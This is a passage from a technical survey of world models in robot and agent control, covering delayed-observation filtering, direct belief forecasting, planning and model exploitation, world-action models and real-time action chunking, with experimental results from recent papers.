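Suppose one model of the cart is always off by 2 cm. Another is off by 40 cm during hard braking near the mark, which makes up 2% of the recording, and is perfect the rest of the time. The second model's average error is only 0.8 cm, but it is the one that will cause a crash. A planner increases the risk because it tends to choose actions whose results the model predicts to be better than they are.

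Image losses have the same weakness. The ball in Pong covers very few pixels, so a model can leave it out and still have a low loss. When Lu, Xia and colleagues gave the region around the ball extra weight in training, new policies trained on the generated images did better with four of the five models. With DIAMOND, a model that generates images directly, the average Pong score rose from −9.6 to −1.0, on a scale from −21 to 21.

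They also found that an agent can play well with a poor model. They froze the finished model of each of the five agents and trained a new policy entirely inside it, using the agent's own learning method. The table gives the scores in the real game.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
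| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

A likely explanation is that the original policy and its model improved together. The model only had to be accurate in situations close to those the current policy reached, and data from new games kept correcting it. Lu, Xia and colleagues tested this by freezing the models partway through training. Two agents clearly got worse, one was slightly affected, and one was not harmed, so the explanation is at best incomplete. Whatever the explanation, an agent's high score is poor evidence that its model will work for a different policy.

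Latent models can also fail because many planners choose the actions whose predicted features end up closest to those of a goal image. A spot just behind a wall may have features very like the present ones and still be many steps away. In *Predictive but Not Plannable*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a multi-step loss and also trained it to judge whether one state can be reached from another within a given number of steps. Success on a task called Wall rose from 52.8% to 83.6%. The gains elsewhere were smaller, and one of the five tasks showed none.

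Prediction error can still be a useful guide if the test resembles how the model will be used. Zholus and colleagues measured it over nine-step rollouts in scenes the models had never seen, and it correlated strongly with success at reaching. It was less informative about particular skills. In a simulated task of pushing an object towards a target, prediction error fell smoothly as training compute grew, but no model had any success until training used about 10²² arithmetic operations.

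## Estimating the present from late, missing or out-of-order observations

An agent with a trained world model can estimate the present by starting from its last reading and running the model through the commands it has sent since that reading was taken. This is straightforward when every reading arrives in order with a fixed delay of d steps. If readings can get lost or arrive out of order, the period between the last complete record and the present contains some readings and some gaps, and the agent has to use the readings and fill in the gaps.

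### Updating a belief around the gaps

Karamzade and colleagues fill the gaps with forecasts from the prior of Dreamer's world model, and use the posterior wherever a reading has arrived. Let $z_\tau$ stand for the whole latent state at step τ, memory included. Starting from the belief it saved just before the earliest missing reading, the agent works through the steps in order and draws each state from

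$$
z_\tau \sim \begin{cases} q(z_\tau \mid z_{\tau-1}, a_{\tau-1}, o_\tau) & \text{if reading } \tau \text{ has arrived,} \\ p(z_\tau \mid z_{\tau-1}, a_{\tau-1}) & \text{if it has not.} \end{cases}
$$

The table shows five steps of the procedure. Readings 1, 2 and 4 arrive without delay, reading 3 arrives two steps late, and reading 5 has not yet arrived by the end. "Correct" means drawing from the posterior, and "predict" means drawing from the prior.

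| Step | Arrives | Starts from | Updates | Belief saved | Readings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading 1 | Start of episode | Correct 1 | Step 1 | None |
| 2 | Reading 2 | Step 1 | Correct 2 | Step 2 | None |
| 3 | Nothing | Step 2 | Predict 3 | Step 2 | None |
| 4 | Reading 4 | Step 2 | Predict 3, correct 4 | Step 2 | Reading 4 |
| 5 | Reading 3 | Step 2 | Correct 3, correct 4, predict 5 | Step 4 | None |

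At step 4 the agent acts on a belief that includes reading 4, but it can't save that belief as a starting point because reading 3 hasn't arrived and may still change it. Once reading 3 arrives, the record is complete up to step 4, so the agent saves its belief for that step and discards the older readings.

A reading that arrives after a newer one can still matter, as the cart shows. Suppose the cart rolls at 10 cm per step, and frames 1 and 2 show it at 10 and 20 cm. Frame 3 is late, and frame 4 arrives first, showing the cart at 50 cm instead of the expected 40 cm, so something has pushed it. If the push came at frame 2, the cart has moved 15 cm per step since then and will reach 65 cm at step 5. If the push came at frame 3, the cart is moving at 20 cm per step and will reach 70 cm. Frame 3 then arrives and shows the cart at 30 cm, so it had not yet sped up and the right estimate is 70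 cm.

While reading 3 is missing, the agent uses reading 4 to correct its estimate for step 4 but not its estimate for step 3. An exact calculation would revise both. Karamzade and colleagues accept this approximation because their version runs faster and needs less data.

The agent can represent its belief with many sampled states. Most experiments used only one, because more improved the results only slightly. At a junction where the cart goes left or right at random, a single sample places the cart on one track and gives the policy little indication that the cart might be on the other.

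The world model trains as if there were no delay. After each episode, the program waits for all outstanding readings and stores them in order, along with their delays. It uses the delays to reconstruct the beliefs the agent could have held at each step, and trains the policy on those beliefs. However, Dreamer improves its policy on imagined rollouts in which no new readings arrive, whereas a real agent keeps receiving them.

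### How the filter performs in simulation

Karamzade and colleagues call the resulting agent DA-Dreamer. They tested it on six simulated bodies, with five training runs each, against three alternatives: DCAC, which uses the augmented state; Encoding, a 2023 method for fully observed tasks; and a version of Dreamer that receives the recent readings stacked into one input, with zeros for the missing ones. The table gives average scores when each reading's delay was a random number of steps from 0 to 20.

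| Body | DCAC | Encoding | Stacked readings | DA-Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,145 | 4,243 | 1,045 | 2,959 |
| Hopper | 6 | 1,707 | 2,982 | 1,714 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 546 | 418 | 856 |
| HumanoidStandup | 139,807 | 118,457 | 101,241 | 195,611 |
| Reacher | −6.6 | −7.2 | −6.7 | −7.1 |
| Swimmer | 34 | 118 | 348 | 350 |

DA-Dreamer was clearly best on the two humanoid tasks. Simple stacking did much better than DA-Dreamer on Hopper, a one-legged jumper, as did Encoding on HalfCheetah. With delays of 0 to 10 steps, DA-Dreamer took the lead on HalfCheetah, and stacking's advantage on Hopper shrank to within the margin of error. Stacking seems to work well when each reading is small, and badly on bodies with many joints.

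In all six tasks, each reading shows the full state, so a reading that arrives after a newer one doesn't matter. The results are therefore better evidence about coping with delay than with out-of-order readings.

The second set of tests is closer to the problem the filter was designed for. A simulated robot arm had to do four tasks using camera images, and no single image shows everything needed for the task. Since no earlier method covered this case, the tests compared the filter with two common workarounds. A "memoryless" agent treats the latest image as current, and a waiting agent stands still until a new image arrives. The table shows the fraction of successful episodes.

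| Task | Waiting, delay 0–5 | Latest image, delay 0–5 | DA-Dreamer, delay 0–5 | Latest image, delay about 20 | DA-Dreamer, delay about 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Close a drawer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slide a plate | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Reach a point | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

At short delays, acting on the latest image alone usually worked well enough, and on the button task it did slightly better than using the filter. At delays of about 20 steps, the memoryless agent failed every task except closing the drawer, which evidently needs little feedback. DA-Dreamer's score of 0.45 on the plate task is uncertain by 0.33 either way.

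Waiting failed on three of the four tasks even at short delays, partly because the researchers cut each episode to 50 steps so that delays would matter. An agent that waits 20 steps for each image can make only two or three informed moves per episode. Waiting could do much better on a task with no deadline.

The filter helped less when the researchers also added random errors to the arm's commands. At delays of about 10 steps, DA-Dreamer pressed the button in 49% of episodes and the memoryless agent in 47%.

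Designers often don't know the delays in advance, so Karamzade and colleagues also trained agents on delays of 0 to 20 steps and tested them on other ranges. DA-Dreamer did much better when the delays were shorter than in training, and only slightly worse when they were mostly longer. DCAC and stacking hardly improved at shorter delays, and stacking did much worse at longer ones.

The filter can also be added after training. A Dreamer agent trained without delays and given the filter only at deployment scored 1,809 on Humanoid with delays of 0 to 10 steps, close to the 1,854 scored by an agent trained with the delays. But on HalfCheetah it scored only 2,642, compared with 4,985 for the agent trained with the delays.

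The filter still chains one-step predictions, so its errors compound across every gap in the observations. The computation at each step also grows in proportion to the longest delay.

### Predicting all the missing states at once

Wu and colleagues' Directly Forecasting Belief Transformer (DFBT) takes the last reading and the commands and rewards since then, and outputs all d missing states in one pass. A transformer is a network that can weigh every part of its input when it computes each output, so the prediction for the present can use the first command in the record directly, without going through the predictions in between.

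The DFBT is first trained on recorded runs and then frozen. SAC then learns a policy that treats the predicted present as if it were an observation. The intermediate predictions also let the critic learn from eight steps of reward at a time.

The bound on a chained prediction's error can grow exponentially with the delay d. Wu and colleagues prove that the DFBT's loss in performance depends on its largest prediction error, but they only assume that this error stays small at long delays. Their measurements on three bodies support the assumption.

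The table gives returns on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is SAC without delay. The third column shows the best result from three augmentation methods: SAC on the augmented state, BPQL and ADRL. DATS and D-Dreamer both predict step by step. D-Dreamer, the agent from *Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models*, preceded DA-Dreamer and was built for constant delays.

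| Body | d | Best augmentation method | DATS | D-Dreamer | DFBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| HalfCheetah | 32 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | 128 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Hopper | 8 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Hopper | 32 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Hopper | 128 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Walker2d | 8 | 1.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
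| Walker2d | 32 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Walker2d | 128 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

With a delay of 8 steps, augmentation matched or beat the DFBT. At 32 steps, the DFBT was well ahead on Walker2d, about level on HalfCheetah and behind on Hopper. At 128 steps it led on every task, though its score of 0.20 on Hopper was still poor.

Good control with a 128-step delay is possible only because these simulations contain almost no randomness. When Wu and colleagues added noise with a probability of 0.001, the DFBT kept most of its lead. But if that is the probability per step, only about 12% of 128-step gaps would contain a disturbance. If disturbances were frequent, no predictor could work out the present from an observation that old.

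Random delays changed the ranking of the methods when delays were short. When the delay varied between 1 and 8 steps, BPQL scored 0.20 on Hopper and the DFBT scored 0.86. BPQL had scored 0.87 with a constant delay of 8 steps, so it did far worse with random delays even though its readings were more recent on average. Holding each reading until it is 8 steps old should recover most of that loss without a predictor.

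### What direct forecasting depends on

The DFBT needs recorded runs in which each command is matched with the state it acted on. On Hopper at d = 32, the score was 0.10 when Wu and colleagues trained the DFBT from scratch alongside the policy, 0.68 when they trained it on recordings beforehand, and 0.84 when they also let it keep learning during policy training. The recordings can come from a delayed system once a program has realigned them, but someone has to collect them, whereas the augmentation methods in the table needed none.

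The DFBT's input includes rewards up to the previous step, which may also help it because undelayed rewards reveal something about recent states. Lee and colleagues rule this out in their problem by delaying rewards together with readings. The DFBT might lose some of its lead if its rewards were delayed in the same way.

The direct method takes about 4 ms per pass, whatever the delay. D-Dreamer took 1.9 ms at a delay of 8 steps, 6.8 ms at 32 and 26.5 ms at 128, so the direct method is slower at short delays and much faster at long ones.

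### Why Dreamer looks strong in one paper and weak in the other

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, D-Dreamer was barely better than a random policy. Karamzade and colleagues report that a closely related agent, DA-Dreamer, beat most of its competitors. The results most likely differ because DA-Dreamer collects new data throughout training, whereas Wu and colleagues trained D-Dreamer on the same fixed recordings as the DFBT. Using the same recordings is a fair way to compare predictors, but it removes the feedback between model and policy that Dreamer normally relies on.

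The delays also differed, with one paper using mostly constant delays of up to 128 steps and the other using random delays of up to 20. Longer delays can't be the main explanation, though, because D-Dreamer already did badly at a constant delay of 8 steps. The papers also compared different methods, and DA-Dreamer wasn't tested against BPQL or ADRL, which were the strongest at short constant delays. Neither paper compares DA-Dreamer with the DFBT, so it's still unclear which is better at, say, random delays of up to 20 steps.

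### Newer comparisons

Most of these studies compare complete agents that differ in many ways. López and Cruz (2026), in *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, changed only the policy's input. They trained SAC on eight simulated tasks at constant delays of 0 to 16 steps, with 20 training runs per setting. The policy received the late reading alone, with the recent commands, or with a forward model's estimate of the present. Their score averages performance over all the delays, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the best single episode by any algorithm.

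On HalfCheetah, SAC scored 0.03 with the late reading alone, 0.19 with the commands added and 0.35 with the forward model added. On a pendulum, where the commands helped more, the scores were 0.18, 0.81 and 0.74. The two additions tied on a reaching task, and neither made a real difference on Hopper or Walker2d. So even at similar delays, the better choice depends on the system.

López and Cruz also improved the training signal by having their critics learn from the true states, which the program looks up once the late readings arrive. The policy still sees only the late reading. The change raised the pendulum score from 0.18 to 0.63 and HalfCheetah's from 0.03 to 0.24. Adding a forward model brought HalfCheetah's score to 0.54, which suggests that better training and better estimates of the present help in partly separate ways. López and Cruz did not test random delays, but they expect a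 policy that sees only the late reading to be brittle under them.

Anand, Anand and Vishe (2026), in *World Models Under Asynchronous Sensor Observations*, studied sensors that refresh at different rates. They held each sensor's last value until the next one arrived and asked what other information a world model should be given. Adding the time of each sensor's next refresh made no measurable difference to the model's predictions of three walking bodies. That makes sense, because the refresh times didn't affect how the bodies moved. Adding them did help in a system built so that a new command took effect only when a sensor refreshed, since the timing then affected the motion.

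The paper recommends giving the model each reading's age, but its evidence for this is weak. In 11 of 18 comparisons on the walking bodies, the model without ages predicted better. That model may have been able to infer the ages, because its input included the last 32 steps and so showed when a value stopped changing.

Some methods add an estimator to existing policies instead of retraining them. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (Mednikov and Gal, 2026) does this for teams of simulated agents that message each other over an unreliable link. For each teammate, an agent runs a Kalman filter containing a learned dynamics model. When messages stop, the agent predicts forward from the last state that a message confirmed. When the next message arrives, it discards the prediction and resumes from the confirmed state, so errors from a long silence don't affect later estimates.

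Mednikov and Gal report that this made policies more robust in every kind of task they tried, most of all in unstable tasks and those that need close coordination. The estimator assumes that messages from the same sender stay in order, so it doesn't solve the problem that DA-Dreamer addresses. To save computing time, it also ignores how the dynamics stretch or shrink an existing error. In an unstable system such as a balanced pole, it would probably underestimate the error in its predictions.

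### Tests on physical robots

All of the experiments above were simulated. Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, used a real four-legged robot that costs $300. Its motors take 76 ms to respond and report only their position, so speed has to be calculated from successive positions, which makes it extremely noisy. In simulation, the robot's gait was worse with joint readings than without them once the noise passed a certain level. The noise in the real position readings was just below that level, and the noise in the speed readings was far above it.

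The researchers therefore replaced the joint readings with a forward model. For each joint, a small network trained on only 390 samples predicted the motor's position from the policy's commands. Its error was 0.003 to 0.03 radians, compared with 0.1 to 1.8 for the physics simulation. The robot walked in every commanded direction, though it drifted slightly clockwise when going forwards.

Weddington and colleagues also tried a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, as the motor model. It was more accurate over a single step, but its errors accumulated when it ran on its own predictions, and its average error rose to 0.070 radians, against 0.028 for the network without memory. They think the recurrent network would do better with thousands of samples per joint, but collecting that many could damage the robot.

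This is evidence that a learned forward model can replace bad feedback on real hardware. It does not test the belief update, because no late reading corrected the motor model. The policy had also learned a steady walking rhythm that needed little feedback, and such a rhythm would be less help to a robot reaching for a moving object.

### Choosing by the length and randomness of the delay

For constant delays of up to about 8 steps, the augmented state with a method like BPQL is the natural first choice, since it did as well as prediction in these experiments and needs no separate model. That threshold is rough, because the effect of an 8-step delay depends on how fast the body moves. If a short delay varies but each reading shows the full state, the designer can make the delay constant by holding every reading until it reaches the same age, then use the same methods.

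An agent that already uses Dreamer may need no extra method for handling very short delays. In *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested random delays of 1 to 5 steps, and plain DreamerV3 still scored fairly high on most of their eight tasks. Their own agent, which learns which recent command is taking effect, did better overall.

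When delays are random and no single reading shows the full state, a filter like DA-Dreamer's is the best-supported choice, though the evidence covers only delays of up to about 20 steps.

At delays of around 32 steps, results are mixed, so a designer should try both augmentation and direct forecasting. At longer delays, direct forecasting gives the best results if there are recordings to train on and the system is nearly deterministic. In a noisy system with a long delay, even a perfect estimator leaves the agent unsure of the present. The designer then has to shorten the delay or make the agent move slowly enough that its errors do little harm.

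## Choosing actions by simulating their consequences

Once an agent has estimated the present state, it can use its forward model to predict and compare the results of different actions. It can do this just before it acts, or it can train in the model beforehand until it has a policy that needs no simulation when it acts. Zhu treats these as separate uses of a world model, and they require quite different resources.

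### Planning before each action or practising beforehand

An agent that plans at decision time proposes several sequences of actions, simulates each one with its forward model and scores the predicted results. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again when the next reading arrives. Engineers call this loop model predictive control.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) is a common way to propose the sequences. It draws random sequences, keeps the best, draws new ones similar to those, and repeats. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) uses the standard settings, in which CEM draws 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds and keeps the best 30 each time. Each sequence covers five steps of the model, so one plan takes 9,000 rollouts, or 45,000 predictions.

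In training by simulated experience, an RL algorithm trains a policy using the model instead of the real system, as in Dreamer. Nearly all the computation happens before deployment, and the finished policy picks each action in one pass without looking ahead.

Planning and policy training both need a model trained on real recordings. When the goal changes, a planner needs only a new scoring rule, while a policy needs another round of practice. A planner can also examine the current situation, which a policy may never have practised.

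### A planning step for the delayed cart

Suppose the cart has to stop as close as possible to a wall without touching it, and can brake at up to 4 m/s². The last reading, now five steps old, puts the cart 1 m from the wall, moving at 1.6 m/s. Since then the agent has sent three commands to coast and two to accelerate at 4 m/s².

The agent first uses the model to simulate those five commands. In the simulation, the cart reaches 0.08, 0.16, 0.24, 0.325 and 0.42 m from the position in the reading, and its speed rises to 2 m/s. The agent then compares braking fully now with coasting for two more steps before braking.

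| Plan starts from | Brake now | Brake two steps later | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated present (0.42 m, 2 m/s) | Stops at 0.92 m | Needs 1.12 m, so hits the wall | Brake now |
| Last reading (0 m, 1.6 m/s) | Stops at 0.32 m | Stops at 0.48 m | Brake later |

An agent that plans from the stale reading chooses to wait, because both options look safe and waiting gets the cart closer to the wall. Replanning at every step doesn't help, since each new reading is also five steps old. The agent coasts for five more steps and starts braking 8 cm from the wall, so the cart hits it at about 1.8 m/s.

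### Why a search finds the model's mistakes

A plan can get the best predicted score because it is good or because the model overrates it. The more plans an agent simulates, the more overrated ones it will find. Researchers call this model exploitation.

Suppose one familiar plan has a true score of 11, which the model predicts exactly. All the other plans are unfamiliar and have a true score of 10. The model's predictions for them are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.

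| Unfamiliar plans tried | Average of their best predicted score | Chance that the agent picks one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 16% |
| 10 | 11.5 | 82% |
| 100 | 12.5 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 13.2 | Almost 100% |

Searching harder makes the predicted score rise and the choice worse, even though the model has no overall bias.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a case where the model rates one policy above another that is actually better. The paper covers systems with finitely many states and actions. It proves that if the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, every imperfect model reverses the order of some pair, unless it ranks all policies correctly or all policies are tied in either the model's ranking or the true one. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem.

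Many of these reversals may be too small to matter. The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before a large one becomes possible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any one-step outcome or set of outcomes. A reversal counts as large if the model and reality each prefer their own choice by more than ε. None can occur as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no more than

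$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate raises H only to 101 steps.

Tian and colleagues measured exploitation by executing CEM's plan in a simulator after every round of search. On Wall, a task that involves moving through a door between two rooms, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The model's predicted cost kept falling throughout the standard 30-round search.

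In seven of the 13 tested combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, so exploitation is common but far from universal.

The trouble on Wall came largely from bad data. The stored positions changed only half as much as the positions visible in the images, and CEM found plans that exploited the mismatch. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the same search succeeded 82% of the time.

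### Ensembles, short rollouts and replanning

One remedy is to score each plan with an ensemble, because separately trained networks are less likely to overrate the same plan. In the example above, averaging five networks with independent errors would cut the chance of a bad choice from 82% to 12% with ten unfamiliar plans, but the chance would still be 72% with 100. Also subtracting one point from each unfamiliar plan, as a penalty for the networks' disagreement about it, would reduce the chance with 100 plans to below 0.1%.

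PETS (Chua and colleagues, 2018) combined an ensemble of networks with replanning. Each network predicted a distribution, so the planner could account for both randomness and missing data. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) reports that this was enough for a model-based agent to compete with model-free ones even after long training.

Janner and colleagues used a similar ensemble to train a policy rather than to plan. Their method, MBPO, starts each rollout from a real recorded state and runs it for only a few steps. SAC then trains the policy on many of these short rollouts.

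Their theory suggests why short rollouts help. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, the model's error is 0.005 per step, and the policy is the one that collected the data. The highest possible return is then 100. With full-length rollouts, the theory guarantees only that the real return is at most 99 below the predicted one, which is almost no guarantee. With five-step rollouts, the real return is at most 5 below the predicted one.

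An improving policy differs from the one that collected the data, which adds further terms to the bound. Under the most cautious form of the bound, the best choice is not to use the model at all. Janner and colleagues justified short rollouts by measuring how well their models worked for new policies, and found that they worked better than the cautious bound assumes. MBPO needed less data from the real environment than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free ones. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends MBPO by adjusting the rollouts according to where the model seems reliable.

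More recent results suggest that the older remedies still help but aren't always enough. When Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among five networks on the Wall task, success rose only from 39% to 61%, perhaps because all five had learned from the same wrong positions. Stopping the search at its best round gave 56% success.

Replanning lets an agent recover from a bad plan. On Wall, success reached 88% when the agent stopped each search after 10 rounds and could make a second plan. On Cube, in which a robot arm moves a block, replanning raised success only from 64% to 70%. Replanning helps less when readings arrive late, because the agent can't detect a mistake for d steps and can't undo a crash by replanning.

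Tian and colleagues propose a different check. A small inverse model infers which actions would have produced the predicted states, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't match. The world models predict one state for every five actions, so the check compares only their sum. Without replanning, the check raised success to 76% on Wall and 79% on Cube, and it added at most 3.1% to planning time. It gave no significant gain where exploitation was rare, and on one such task success fell from 67% to 52%.

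Another option is to retrain the model on plans whose outcomes it predicts wrongly. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) runs the planner's actions in an accurate simulator and fine-tunes the model on the results. This is practical only if such a simulator exists or if it is safe to try bad plans on the real system.

The agent can also search less. *CriticJEPA* (2026) argues that world models work better for judging actions proposed by another system than for open-ended search.

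### DreamSteer

Cui, Arnaud and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMSTEER*, used a world model as a judge on a real robot arm. The arm's policy was π0, which produces an action chunk (a block of several future actions) in one pass. DreamSteer leaves the policy unchanged and chooses among its proposals:

1. The policy proposes five chunks of ten actions each. The program adds eight fixed movements, such as moving left or closing the gripper.
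2. A world model predicts the result of each of the 13 candidates as image features, and a decoder turns the features into pictures.
3. A separate value model scores how much progress the pictures show towards the written instruction.
4. The robot executes the candidate with the highest score.

None of the three models' training data came from the test environment. The task was to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it in a container, with 20 trials for each of four objects.

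| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| π0 alone | 24% |
| Best of five π0 proposals | 43% |
| Best of the eight fixed movements | 0% |
| Random choice from all 13 candidates | 0% |
| Best of all 13 (DreamSteer) | 66% |

Ranking π0's own proposals already helped a good deal, so the policy could often produce a useful chunk but didn't reliably pick it. The fixed movements were useless alone, but they helped when the gripper was near the object and none of the policy's proposals would move the gripper into position to grasp it. In a second test, where the robot had to reach for the object named in the instruction, DreamSteer raised accuracy from 39% to 56%. That gain is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

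The value model's scores for predicted and real clips had a correlation of only 0.66, but this was evidently good enough for choosing among 13 candidates. Searching so few candidates also leaves much less room for exploiting model errors than searching thousands. DreamSteer failed when no candidate was good, or when different outcomes looked alike from the single camera view.

Each choice took about 13 seconds, or roughly one second per candidate. Cui and colleagues evaluated the candidates one after another and expect that running them in parallel would be much faster. That delay is tolerable when the objects stay still, but the cart would travel 26 m in that time.

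### World-action models

DreamSteer combines separately trained models, whereas a world-action model learns to predict future observations and produce actions together. *World Action Models*, published by Wang, Shi and colleagues in May 2026, is the first systematic survey of these systems. The survey sorts about a hundred papers into two groups, cascaded and joint, according to The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*.

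A cascaded design first predicts how the scene will change, usually as video, and then derives the actions from the prediction. For example, UniPi generates a video of the task being done, and an inverse model works out the movements between frames. Because the video generator takes no action as input, it can show a cart stopping before it hits the wall but can't compare the results of braking now and braking later.

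A joint design produces the future frames and the actions in one model. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) explains that errors in predicting the scene then also train the part that produces actions, whereas a cascaded design only passes the predicted frames to that part. The review finds that the field has moved towards joint designs. Some can also judge actions. For example, NVIDIA's Cosmos Policy predicts observations and values as well as actions, and *Physical AI* (2026) notes that it can use these predictions to compare candidate actions before acting.

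Both designs can learn from video without action labels, such as film of people doing housework. But realistic video isn't necessarily useful for control. The Decoder describes a benchmark that tests whether a robot could carry out the movements in a generated video. Many models that produced convincing video scored close to zero. Speed is also a problem. A joint model called DreamZero makes about seven predictions a second, while robot controllers typically run at about 50 times a second.

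### When prediction at run time helps

World-action models might work well because they predict the future while acting, or because learning to predict improved how they represent movement. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of one model to separate these explanations. The table gives each version's success rates on two simulated benchmarks, RoboTwin for two-armed robots and LIBERO for a single arm.

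| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Generates future and actions jointly | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Generates future first, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Learns to predict video, but generates none at run time | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Never learns to predict video | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Generating video of the future at run time made little difference on average, but learning to predict it clearly helped. On a real towel-folding task, the version that never learned to predict video succeeded 10% of the time. Skipping the generation also cut the time per action chunk from 810 ms, in the cascaded version, to 190 ms.

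These tests mostly resembled the training data. In September 2026, Zhou, Ni and colleagues repeated the comparison under harder conditions in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, using the same architecture and training settings. On ordinary LIBERO tasks, the version that generated the future scored 97.8% and the version that skipped this step scored 96.9%. The table shows the results on the harder tests. Its last column is for a third version, Simple-WAM, which only begins to generate the future.

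| Test | Generates the future | Skips the future | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed cameras, lighting, layout and so on | 67.7% | 53.8% | 79.5% |
| 10 demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50 | 97.0% | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| New tasks, no data | 6.3% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| New tasks, video without action labels | 69.9% | 5.9% | 73.6% |
| Time per action chunk | 287 ms | 62 ms | 75 ms |

Prediction at run time matters most when conditions differ from training. The largest gap was on new tasks that the model had only seen on video. The result was similar on a real two-armed robot, where, after training on video of a new task, Simple-WAM succeeded in 88% of trials, the version that generates the future in 69%, and the version that skips that step in 10%.

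Simple-WAM works because the robot can choose actions without a finished picture of the future. Its video model normally turns random noise into clear frames over ten passes, but Zhou and colleagues found that nearly all of the benefit came from the first pass, when the frames are still pure noise. The benefit comes from the network's internal activity as it begins to predict, which the action-producing part reads directly.

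When the researchers replaced the video model's noise input with zeros or learned placeholders, success on one set of new tasks fell from 97% to about 10%, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the result. Noise probably works better because the video model received it during its original training. *iWAM* (2026) also runs its video model once per decision and passes the model's internal activity to the policy.

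The results come from a 5-billion-parameter video model with no earlier training on large robot datasets, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for other models. Training on large robot datasets may provide some of the same robustness. π0.5, a successor to π0 that had such training and generates no video, scored 84.4% under the changed conditions, better than any version in the table. But it can't learn from video without action labels, and it scored only 9.4% on the new tasks.

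## Keeping a robot moving while its policy computes

A vision-language-action (VLA) model such as π0 takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds to compute its next actions, but a robot arm typically needs a new command every 20 ms. VLA models therefore produce an action chunk, often of 50 actions, in a single pass. The simplest way to use chunks is for the robot to execute part of one, then stop while the model computes the next.

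Waiting makes the robot slow to react. In *VLASH*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) calculated the longest delay between an event and the first action that takes it into account. If computing a chunk takes 29 ms and the robot executes half a second of actions from each one, it can take up to 559 ms to react. If it computes new chunks continuously while moving, the maximum falls to 59 ms.

### What goes wrong between chunks

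Suppose each chunk holds 16 actions and takes d = 4 control steps to compute, and the policy starts computing a new chunk every five steps. The robot is already executing chunk A when the policy starts computing chunk B at step 0.

| Steps | Robot executes | Policy computes | Age of the image behind each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Chunk A | Chunk B, from the image at step 0 | 5–8 steps |
| 4 | Chunk B, starting with its fifth action | Nothing | 4 steps |
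| 5–8 | Chunk B | Chunk C, from the image at step 5 | 5–8 steps |
| 9 | Chunk C, starting with its fifth action | Nothing | 4 steps |

The robot discards the first four actions of chunk B because they were meant for steps 0 to 3. Agouzoul describes three problems with this naive method:

- The robot may jump when it changes chunks. If chunk A was going over an obstacle and chunk B goes under it, the switch at step 4 causes a violent change of direction.
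- Each chunk starts from a stale observation. By the time chunk B takes over, its image is four steps old.
- The robot can't react in the middle of a chunk. If someone moves a cup at step 1, the robot's actions won't reflect this until step 9.

Averaging the two chunks doesn't solve the first problem, since the average of going over and going under may hit the obstacle.

### Continuing from the committed actions

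Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, introduced a way to prevent jumps without retraining the policy. Their method, inference-time real-time chunking, applies to policies that start with random noise and refine it into a chunk over several passes. At step 0, the program already knows that the robot will execute chunk A's actions for steps 0 to 3. It fixes those actions and makes the policy fill in the rest of chunk B to match, much as photo software fills in a missing part of a picture:

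1. The program gives each action in chunk A a weight. The weight is 1 for steps 0 to 3, then falls from 0.71 at step 4 to 0.01 at step 10, where chunk A ends. Steps 11 to 15 have no weight, so the policy is free to choose those actions.
2. On each pass, the policy estimates the finished chunk B. The program compares this estimate with chunk A, using the weights.
3. The program calculates how to change the unfinished chunk to reduce the difference, and adds this adjustment to the policy's own refinement.

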